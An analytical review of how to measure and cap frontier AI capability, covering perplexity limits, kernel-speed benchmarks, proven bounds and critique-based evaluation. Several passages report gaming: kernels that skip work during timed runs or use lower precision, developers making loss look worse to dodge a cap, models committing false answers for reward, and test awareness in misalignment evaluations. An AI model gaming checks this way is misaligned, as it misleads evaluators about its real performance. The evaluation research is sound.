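In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to decide how capable AI systems should be allowed to become. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, made the technical case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many methods for building AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

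Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 summarises the ones Pachocki gives in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Perplexity covers a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as easily as a fixed set of questions, and may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

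Pachocki published figures for 13 released or deployed models and one internal model, measured on code from OpenAI's software that the company had held back from training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A test with a ceiling could easily have hidden such an acceleration.

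The significance of the acceleration is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Newer models could also have learned from more code in a similar style, which would improve their predictions on this sample more than on other text.

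Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures, publishes Anthropic's own and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

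| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper one (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

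His second objection is that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training goal. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Scoring badly on purpose on a broad set of useful tasks is harder, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Most of the exploits in earlier sections raise a score, but a limit gives developers a reason to lower one, and held-out cases don't protect against that.

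Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the underlying models got stronger. He calls this only suggestive, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares the worry about reinforcement learning but thinks Kaplan takes these scores too literally.

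Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this result carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, particularly if companies put all their effort into the parts of training that the cap left free.

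I think the more basic difficulty in measuring superhuman ability is that the scale has no useful human reference point. Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people, but people were already worse than small models at predicting text in 2022. Knowing a person's perplexity on OpenAI's code would help very little in determining when a model becomes better than people at research or persuasion. Someone would have to find that point with other tests and then work out which loss it corresponds to, and the table shows how much that correspondence can shift.

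The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, which Pachocki himself lists among the measure's weaknesses, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's internal model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. Apart from sampling error, the entropy of that code cannot be higher than the loss of the best predictor so far, so the minimum is somewhere between 0 and 0.732. Anthropic's lower figures (0.225 for its best internal model) do not narrow this range, because each company uses its own data and units.

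Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The index would detect capabilities in models like o3 that perplexity does not reflect, but it is built from benchmarks, which can't measure improvement beyond their maximum score.

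## Where scores stop rising because the optimum is reached

When scores on a test level off, the systems may have found the best possible result, or they may just be stuck. To tell which, testers need to know how good a result can be. Of the four things people call a "limit," only a proven optimum or a proven bound provides this information.

| What people call the limit | Example | What it means if scores level off there |
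|---|---|---|
| Proven optimum | a route that mathematicians have proved to be the shortest | nothing is left to gain |
| Proven bound | a proof that no route is shorter than 980 km | at most the distance to the bound is left to gain |
| Best result so far | the current record | nobody has found anything better yet |
| Believed limit | a running time that nobody has beaten in decades | experts expect no improvement, but they may be wrong |

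### Measuring how much is left

Suppose an expert's program takes 10 milliseconds, and someone has proved that no program can do the same task in less than 4. The speed-up over the expert can never exceed 10/4 = 2.5. A program that takes T milliseconds has closed (10 − T)/(10 − 4) of the gap between the expert's time and the bound.

| Running time | Speed-up | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
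| 10 ms | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 ms | 2.00 | 83% |
| 4.2 ms | 2.38 | 97% |
| 4 ms | 2.50 | 100% |

A speed-up of 2.38 is close to the maximum possible on this task, though some other tasks allow hundredfold gains. If speed-ups level off at about 2.4, it is because the task allows little more, not because the systems have stopped improving.

A proven bound is most useful for estimating headroom when it is close to the optimum. Suppose a baseline program takes 10 ms and the best possible program takes 5 ms, but mathematicians can prove only that no program takes less than 4 ms. The best program then seems to have 17 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the bound still to close. If they can prove only that no program takes less than 1 ms, the same program seems to have 44 per cent left. A bound that no program can attain always overstates the headroom, so testers may wait for improvements that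 are impossible.

When the expert's program is slow, the share of the gap closed can hide a large possible speed-up. If the expert's program takes 100 ms and the bound is still 4 ms, a program that takes 8 ms has closed 96 per cent of the gap, but another program might be twice as fast. It is therefore worth reporting both the share closed and the largest speed-up still possible.

### Limits calculated from hardware

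The speed of a graphics processor (GPU) limits how fast a program can run on it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the chip maker NVIDIA built on this idea. The test has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. In each task, a system must write a fast kernel, a program that performs one operation, or several combined ones, on a GPU. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest that a chip could do a job.

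A tool called SOLAR calculates the limit for each task. It counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes that have to move between the processor and its main memory. The limit is

T_SOL = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second).

At best, the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, so it finishes when the slower of the two is done. One task, from the language model Jamba, multiplies a large table of numbers by a matrix and adds the result to earlier values. Moving its 126 megabytes takes about 0.016 ms at the chip's peak rate of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 ms, so the task takes at least that long.

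If a kernel takes time T and the baseline program takes T_b, a correct kernel scores

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, a kernel at the limit scores 1, and an incorrect kernel scores 0. If f is the share of the gap between baseline and limit that a correct kernel closes, the formula is equivalent to S = 1/(2 − f). With a baseline of 10 ms and a limit of 4 ms, a kernel that takes 5 ms scores 0.86 and one that takes 4.2 ms scores 0.97.

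Lin and colleagues had AI agents write kernels for all 235 tasks. Measured against ordinary PyTorch code, the median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63 per cent of the gap. Speed-up alone was a poor guide to how much of the gap remained. Among kernels three times as fast as the PyTorch code, some had closed less than 20 per cent of it and others more than 80. Lin and colleagues also support their score by citing its 0.98 correlation with the share of the gap closed, but this is weak evidence because the score is calculated from that share alone.

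The fastest of these kernels became the baseline for later entrants, who therefore needed a faster kernel to get the same score. By 11 November 2026, a system from Amazon led three of the test's four public rankings. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ran more than a thousand AI agents at once. The table shows its scores and average speed-ups over the baseline, next to the speed-up that a kernel at the limit would achieve. The last column gives the ratio of the two speed-ups.

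| Tasks | Score | Speed-up so far | Speed-up at the limit | Most that is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 times |
| Combined operations | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 times |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 times |

The tasks with the highest scores also have the most room for improvement. On low-precision tasks, the baseline is so far from the limit that even a fourfold speed-up would close only a small part of the original gap. For most of the search, Qu and colleagues had their agents maximise speed-up instead of the official score, because the score flattens at high speeds.

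### How reliable a calculated limit is

The figures in the last column are upper limits on the remaining gains, since a real chip may never reach its theoretical peak. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits in several ways for KernelBench, an older set of kernel tasks. The simpler method assumes that the processor has unlimited fast memory, so each number has to travel from main memory only once. By this method, PyTorch code for single operations could become 4.3 times as fast on average. Another method accounts for the chip's limited fast memory, which forces programs to fetch some numbers repeatedly. It gives a speed-up of only 1.9 times, less than half the simpler method's limit.

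A calculated limit can also be longer than the best possible time, because counting operations assumes a particular way of doing the task. One part of DeepSeek's language models multiplies four tables of numbers together. Multiplying them in the best order takes about half as much arithmetic as working from left to right, so a limit based on the left-to-right order could be about twice the best possible time. SOLAR also uses only the size of the inputs, not their values. If a table consists mostly of zeros, a kernel that skips them could beat the calculated limit without cheating.

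When a kernel seems to run faster than the limit, either the limit or the measurement is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat every such case as a reason to check both. One exploit they found would produce such a case. The kernel did the whole calculation once, which left a correct answer in memory and passed the correctness check. It then did no work in the repeat runs that the evaluator timed, so those runs took almost no time.

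This check catches only exploits that produce impossible times, so Lin and colleagues also inspected the code and tested for known tricks. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. In 259 of them, the kernel calculated with less precise numbers than the task required, which saves time but does not necessarily produce an impossible time. *CANN Bench* (2026), which scores kernels for another kind of AI chip, requires evidence that the submitted kernel did the work on that chip.

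Capping scores at the maximum hides impossible results. A kernel that takes 3 ms when the limit is 4 ms and the baseline is 10 ms should score 1.2 by the formula, which would alert testers. Qu and colleagues infer from their results that the public site caps each score at 1, so testers can't tell an impossible result from a perfect one unless they also compare the running times.

The limit must also depend on the task, not on the program under test. *CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a kernel by the share of the attainable speed it reaches, but calculates that attainable speed from the amount of data the kernel itself moves. In the paper's example, AI models increased a kernel's operations per second to about 2.6 times the original rate, and its score rose from 0.4 to 78.6 per cent. Most of that increase must have come from a change in the limit. Under this method, a kernel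 that wastes time moving data back and forth gets a lower limit and can score well without being fast.

### Searches that stall before the limit

When the best score so far is known but the best possible score is not, a flat score may just mean that one search has stopped finding improvements. On one SOL-ExecBench task, a single AI agent got stuck at 0.441. In *KernelArc*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to several agents that tried different approaches and shared their conclusions. These agents reached 0.546, so the first agent had not hit the hardware's limit.

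A larger search does not always avoid this problem. Three months later, Qu and colleagues' system finished the same task with a kernel that ran at 0.96 times the baseline's speed. A kernel that scores 0.546 is faster than the baseline, so unless the baseline had changed in the meantime, the thousand agents had not found a kernel as good as one that already existed.

Searches can also stall because the next improvement requires a temporary loss. In another task, the Amazon system had a kernel 9.71 times as fast as the baseline. An agent replaced a central part of it with a new design suited to the chip, and the speed-up fell to 1.52. A second agent repaired the new design, which raised the speed-up to 7.10. A third combined it with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and the search eventually reached 27.36. If the system had kept only improvements, it would have discarded the new design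 after the first attempt.

The shape of a progress curve is also weak evidence of whether a score has reached its optimum. In the Amazon search, each group of tasks made between 73 and 85 per cent of its total improvement in the first 15 per cent of the time. Progress then slowed, although by the calculated limits the kernels might still become two to four times as fast.

### Solved routes and games

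When a problem's optimum is known, we can measure how close a solution comes to it. In the Korean bar tour, the route that Helsgaun found within an hour was 0.09 per cent longer than the proven shortest one. If a test scored each tour by dividing the shortest length by the tour's length, Helsgaun's route would score 0.999 and the shortest would score 1. On such a problem, the scores of good and perfect solvers differ mostly in the third or fourth decimal place.

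For larger problems, a bound can be nearly as useful as a proof of the optimum. Mathematicians have not found the shortest tour of a well-known list of 1.9 million places around the world, but they have proved that the best known tour is at most about 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest, so no future system can shorten it by more than that.

Testers can use solved problems to interpret a flat score on unsolved ones. If a system finds the proven optimum on 95 of 100 solved routing problems, and its results on similar unsolved problems stop improving, those results are probably near the optimum too. The inference is weaker if the unsolved problems have much longer routes or unusual layouts, since mathematicians may have solved the others because they were easier.

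Checkers is a draw from the normal starting position if both sides play perfectly, as Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 after computations that began in 1989. A program that never loses therefore cannot do better against a perfect opponent. It could still win more often against people by steering the game towards positions in which they tend to make mistakes, so two perfect programs can have different results against the same human players.

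Nobody has solved chess, but computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In these positions, testers can count how often a system's move throws away a win or a draw, without asking an expert. For more than a century, chess books wrongly treated some positions with two bishops against a knight as draws. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's computer analysis showed that the side with the bishops can usually win, although it may need up to 66 moves.

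Researchers can measure distance from the optimum even more directly in poker. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, they can calculate how much a strategy would lose on average to an opponent who knows it and always makes the best reply. This average loss is called the strategy's exploitability, and it is zero for perfect play when the players take turns as dealer. Measuring it requires no human player or rival program.

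In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published Cepheus, a strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em with an exploitability just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) They considered the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play could not distinguish Cepheus from a perfect strategy. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Results vary by about 5 big blinds per hand, so luck would still shift the lifetime average by about 0.0006 big blinds, and even a perfect opponent could not be confident of finishing ahead.

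Poker programs were better than professionals well before they were close to perfect. The program Polaris beat a group of professionals at this game in 2008. The first calculations of exploitability for the full game, in 2011, showed that even the best programs from the previous year's computer competition could lose more than a tenth of a big blind per hand, over a hundred times as much as Cepheus. Beating people is therefore weak evidence of how much a program can still improve.

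Top chess programs draw most of their games when they start from the normal position. Many experts take this as a sign that perfect play leads to a draw, but it doesn't prove it, because two programs could share a weakness that neither exploits. The draws also make it hard to see which program is stronger. If one program wins 1.5 per cent of its games against another, loses 0.5 per cent and draws the rest, it would take about 800 games for its expected lead to reach twice the standard error. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore often start games from positions that favour one side, and have each program play both sides. A stronger program can then win with the better position and draw with the worse one.

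### Believed limits that turned out to be wrong

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, is one of the most common calculations in computing. Computing it directly for n samples takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

The best known method for multiplying two n-bit numbers also took about n log n steps. Harvey, who published that method with Joris van der Hoeven in 2021, notes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that researchers widely believed n log n to be optimal.

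On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written manuscripts, including algorithms that beat both limits. These algorithms, for the Fourier transform and for multiplication, take about n(log n)^c steps, where c is very slightly less than 1. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) points out that n log n had been a barrier since the 1960s.

No speed test could have revealed this improvement. In the first version of the multiplication algorithm, c is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². Ignoring constant factors, the speedup would first appear around the 55th decimal place, even for numbers with 10⁸⁰ bits. Harvey still considers it an enormous theoretical advance, because earlier improvements to the multiplication bound were smaller than any fixed power of log n.

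On 24 November OpenAI replaced the believed limit on how few steps a Fourier transform needs with a proven one. About n√(log n) steps are enough, and no method can use fewer, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log n. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this kind of calculation, in which each step multiplies two values by constants and adds them. The proofs of the upper and lower limits passed Lean's checks, and someone outside the company rebuilt them within a day.

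Jacques Morgenstern gave the old belief some mathematical support in 1973, when he proved that the transform needs about n log n steps if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1. His theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to the new circuits, because they can use larger constants. Before relying on a proven bound, testers have to check that every allowed solution meets the proof's conditions.

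The new optimum hardly affects tests that time real programs. Maier estimates that going from log n to its square root would cut the steps for a million samples by a factor of four to five at most, before constant factors. The model also ignores the time needed to move data, which takes most of the running time in practice. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) accepts that the fast Fourier transform is no longer the fastest method, but only in a "VERY theoretical sense". A benchmark for Fourier programs would still need a bound based on the hardware.

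Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication, overestimating how much it could be improved. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. By 2024, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25, so about two-thirds of the expected reduction from 2.371 to 2 was impossible.

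An intermediate result from this work could easily have been mistaken for a limit. In October OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and three mathematicians then showed that this type of argument could not produce anything better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this ruled out further progress with one approach but left open whether a different approach could do better. Only the November proof covered all methods.

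Even a bound that covers all methods may be too low to be useful. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two tables of size n takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,024, that is about 3 million. The usual method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about 282 million. This gap does not mean that programs for tables of this size could become a hundred times as efficient. The exponent describes what happens as tables grow without limit, and a method that approaches it may have no advantage at practical sizes.

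### How noise hides differences near the optimum

Tests that measure time often stop separating systems before any system reaches the optimum. Suppose the best possible time is 4 ms, and each measurement varies by about 2 per cent, or 0.08 ms. One program takes 4.4 ms and another takes 4.2 ms, which is half as far from the optimum. Two timings of each are enough for the expected difference to exceed twice its standard error. Now suppose better systems produce programs that take 4.04 and 4.02 ms. The second is again half as far from the optimum, but meeting the same standard would take about 130 timings of each, because a difference one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many timings.

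Repeating a measurement does not average out every error. Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock at 1,500 MHz, clear its cache before each run and average three sets of 50 timed runs. Qu and colleagues' chips could run at up to 1,965 MHz, and their timings were about 1.19 times as fast as the official ones. If someone compared such timings with a limit calculated for the slower clock, a kernel that was 19 per cent slower than the limit would appear to reach it.

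Noise also complicates the search for exploits. A perfect program should appear to beat the limit in about half of its timings by chance. Testers therefore need to investigate results that beat it by clearly more than the measurement error. If timings vary by 2 per cent, noise can explain why a program appears 2 per cent faster than the limit, but not 30 per cent faster.

Rankings are especially sensitive to noise when the top scores are close. The late stages of the Amazon search improved scores only slightly, but these small gains decided many of the system's places on individual tasks. The public rankings give scores to six decimal places, and timing the same kernels again on another day would show how many of those digits are meaningful.

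Tests with exact evaluators do not have this problem. A computer can add up a route's travel time without error, so a tour that is one second shorter is better, even on a journey of 178 days, though the difference may not matter in practice. Such a test can separate systems until they reach the optimum.

### What testers can do next

The easiest response to crowded scores is to use a faster baseline, as SOL-ExecBench does. With a limit of 4 ms and a baseline of 10 ms, programs that take 5 ms and 4.2 ms score 0.86 and 0.97. With a baseline of 5 ms, they score 0.50 and 0.83. The faster baseline triples the difference between them, but it magnifies measurement errors too and gives the programs no more room to improve. Old scores also can't be compared with new ones. Once the baseline gets close to the limit, Lin and colleagues consider the task solved and stop accepting submissions.

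Larger instances can create new headroom. Many programs can find the shortest route through 50 stops, but far fewer can find it through 50,000. Zhu and colleagues test each operation at five input sizes, from a few kilobytes of data to more than a gigabyte. A kernel that outperforms others at one size may not do so at another, so testers should report the sizes separately. Larger instances also have drawbacks. Testers may be unable to prove the optimum, in which case they would have to work with a bound and accept that some of the headroom may not be real. Larger instances may also favor whoever has the most computing power.

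Tighter time limits can separate systems that all reach the optimum eventually. If every system finds the shortest route within eight hours, testers can compare their routes after ten minutes or record how long each system takes to find the shortest one. Speed chess can separate strong players in the same way, because they make more mistakes when they have less time.

Which search method wins can depend on whether the budget is measured in time or in attempts. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which kernel to improve next, one using a language model and the other a fixed formula. After 24 hours, the language model's search had the better kernel on 35 of 38 tasks. After the same number of correct attempts, it was ahead on only 15 tasks and behind on the other 23. Its lead at 24 hours came from making 2.4 times as many correct attempts in that time. A laboratory with a deadline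 would prefer the language model, but one that pays for each attempt might not.

Testers can also score the cost of a result once its quality can no longer improve. If two systems find the same 1,000 km route, one using $2 of computing and the other $200, the cheaper one is more useful. To prevent cheap but poor answers from winning, testers can require each result to be within, say, 0.1 per cent of the optimum before they compare costs. Prices change, so testers should also record processor time and the type of chip.

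The best possible score for forecasts or text prediction is unknown, so a tighter budget could show which system learns faster but not whether either has reached the optimum. Testers can add solved instances, or create them by simulating events with known probabilities. If a system's forecasts match those probabilities, it has no room to improve on the simulated events, and testers can see what its scores look like when chance is the only remaining source of error.

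## Comparing systems when there is neither a key nor an objective

Long arguments, advice and business strategy have no trusted answer key, and people rarely agree on an objective for them. Testers can still tell which of two systems is better at some of this work, much as chess organisations rank players without knowing what perfect play looks like.

Chess ratings depend only on results. In the common Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points higher should therefore average about 0.91 per game.

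Ratings can rank players that no human can judge. Suppose one chess program is rated 800 points above the world champion and another is rated 1,200 points above. In 100 games, the champion would score about 1 point against the first and 0.1 against the second, so a match against the champion would hardly separate them. But the second program would score about 91 points in 100 games against the first. Manheim notes that games between programs are how we know they took around a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best grandmasters.

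A single rating works only if strength is roughly consistent across opponents. If program A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit the results.

### Work without winners

Manheim argues that this method does not carry over to non-competitive work, because nothing like the rules of chess determines which system has won. He imagines an AI system that recommends a treatment doctors believe is harmful, although it would work better than theirs. The doctors would reject it, so nobody would learn that the system was right. Superhuman ability can also go unnoticed when outcomes are measured. Driverless cars have to obey speed limits, so their crash records can't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

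I think the argument is stronger for strategy than for medicine. A randomised trial could show that the unpopular treatment works, if doctors and regulators allowed one. A company can't try two strategies under identical conditions, and the results may take years and depend heavily on luck.

Testers can turn such work into a contest by asking people which of two answers they prefer and calculating ratings from the votes. These ratings measure what the voters like, so they reward better advice only if the voters can recognise it. Expert voters help, but they are expensive and hard to keep. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions faced by European executives, relies on expert evaluators. It acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

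Some work looks competitive but has no single way to win. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* uses persuasion as an example. A system might be better than anyone at getting people to donate $5 but worse than many people at getting them to join a monastery. The result could also depend on whether people know they are talking to an AI and whether the system can read their online posts.

### Systems that question and attack each other

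Marro and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a contest between AI models on work that is too long or difficult for people to check in full. The models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in each other's answers. People rule only on specific alleged errors.

The method relies on errors being easier to confirm than whole answers. A mathematician may be unable to check a 50-page proof but can often check whether one counterexample refutes one step. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness. Other examples are a failing test case for a program and two contradictory statements in an answer.

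A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model then looks for a flaw in either, and one confirmed flaw is enough to remove the question. This stops a model from gaining points with a question that is impossible or that it cannot answer itself.

The other models then answer the remaining questions. The model that wrote each question either accepts an answer or claims it contains an error, and the two models can debate that claim for up to five turns each. A panel of the models not involved in the dispute then votes on it. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands; otherwise, a person decides.

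The author wins if the other model gives no answer, if the alleged error is confirmed, or if the answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. Otherwise, the result does not count if the dispute shows that the question was badly posed or if nobody can settle the dispute. In all remaining cases, the answerer wins.

The chance that the answerer wins is modelled as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(β − θ))),

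where β is the answerer's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50 per cent if they are equal, 88 per cent if β is 2 higher, and 12 per cent if it is 2 lower. This is the same curve as in chess ratings, with questions as the opponents, and one unit corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is, because the model estimates difficulty from the results.

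A question's difficulty is θ = α + δ, where α describes the model that wrote it and δ the individual question. A high α means that other models often fail the author's questions, but it reflects both skill at writing hard questions and skill at finding errors in answers. When an answer stands, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed an error, and the result alone doesn't show which. Marro and colleagues therefore do not treat α as a measure of general ability.

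### The mathematics experiment

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas, and GPT-3.5 in only 8. Seven models answered each of the 271 valid questions, and the answerers won about 65 per cent of the 1,897 matchups.

The scores were stable. Marro and colleagues estimated them from four-fifths of the questions and used them to predict the results on the rest. These predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always predicting that the answerer would win. Changing the instructions to the models also had little effect on the ranking.

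The ranking agreed fairly well with those from three ordinary mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But four of the eight models scored above 80 per cent on all three competitions, and the other four scored below 28 per cent. A method that separated these two groups and then ordered the models within each at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the strongest.

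Marro and colleagues also tested whether people could still adjudicate once models are far better than people at mathematics. To simulate this, they replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Even with GPT-3.5 adjudicating, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1 for answerers. They infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

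This result is less impressive than it sounds, because people ruled on only 61 disputes in the main experiment, 44 of them about answers to valid questions. The panel, which included much stronger models, settled almost everything else. Even a poor adjudicator would therefore have been unlikely to change the ranking.

In a separate, more direct check, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as a stand-in for the truth. By its verdicts, GPT-3.5 answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly, but 95 per cent of its critiques were sound. This supports the idea that judging a specific answer can be much easier than producing one. The evidence would be more convincing if people had supplied the verdicts, since the two models may share mistakes.

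### Errors that survive

An answer that survives every attack may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2 per cent) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4 per cent for pairs among the four strongest models.

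The low rate among strong models is encouraging, but it does not rule out errors they share. If all eight models treat the same false theorem as true, no critic will challenge an answer that uses it, and the surviving answers will agree. A person might notice the error, but people see only disputed answers, so they would never see this one.

Models that act as judges share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised judging model, Jev Choice, was confident but disagreed with the reference label. Three language models judged the same cases and gave the same answer as Jev Choice in at least 242 of 252 verdicts. A majority vote would have corrected almost none of these apparent errors. Some of the labels may be wrong, as the audits of answer keys found elsewhere, but we can't tell which ones from the models' agreement.

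Critics trained on different data, or rewarded for finding errors that others missed, might reveal more of these mistakes. Marro and colleagues also suggest running stronger critics on old answers. An answer that wins today could then lose next year. Rechecking answers this way makes the test more accurate, but it also means that a score is valid only for the critics used.

The method also requires errors that someone can point to, such as a wrong step in a proof. A cautious business plan may be worse than a bold one without containing any mistake. Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and leave open whether it would work for policy analysis or creative writing.

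### Credit for separating other systems

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, go further by removing the judge. They argue that any absolute scale has problems above human ability, because examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and checkable. In their approach, adversarial psychometrics, a system earns credit for questions that distinguish the other systems from one another.

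In one version, a model writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Five other models each give a probability that the committed answer is yes. Each of the five receives a Brier score, and the first model is rewarded for the variance of their probabilities. The variance is zero if all five give 0.5, and about 0.15 if three give 0.9 and two give 0.1. For example, the question "Does France share a land border with Brazil?" can separate models that account for French Guiana from those that do not.

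The reward is meant to discourage questions about private information. If a model writes a question about whether it is thinking of an even number, sensible opponents will all assign a probability of 0.5 and the model will earn no reward, so no one has to decide whether the question was fair.

The first experiment tested 11 models, giving them little or no time to reason before answering. Their scores correlated at 0.94 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. As with Marro and colleagues' experiment, this mostly shows that the method works where other tests already do.

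Without a judge, however, a model can commit to a false answer. In the version where models wrote short programs with a definite output, 87 per cent of the commitments were correct. The false ones earned 2.4 times as much reward as the correct ones, and GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score, was the least honest author. In another experiment, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". An opponent answered 0.5 from then on because the author was unpredictable.

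The game therefore partly measures how well a model predicts the other players, which may be a real ability but is different from knowing the right answer. Authors can also earn credit by separating weak models from strong ones, which provides little information about the strongest. Drawing opponents more often from the top of the ranking would give authors a reason to write questions that separate the best systems.

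### Consistency checks

Testers can sometimes prove that a system has made an error without knowing the correct answer or comparing it with another system. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of answers that break rules any correct set must follow. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI system making bail decisions released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

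Such a check can also show the minimum size of an error. Suppose a system gives a 70 per cent chance that a company will go bankrupt by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance that it will not. The two add up to 120 per cent instead of 100, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more, even though nobody yet knows what will happen.

Passing the checks shows much less. A chess program that rates every position as equal never contradicts itself but is useless. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50 per cent chance passes the bankruptcy check. A system could become more consistent while getting worse, for example by ignoring evidence that it sometimes misinterprets.

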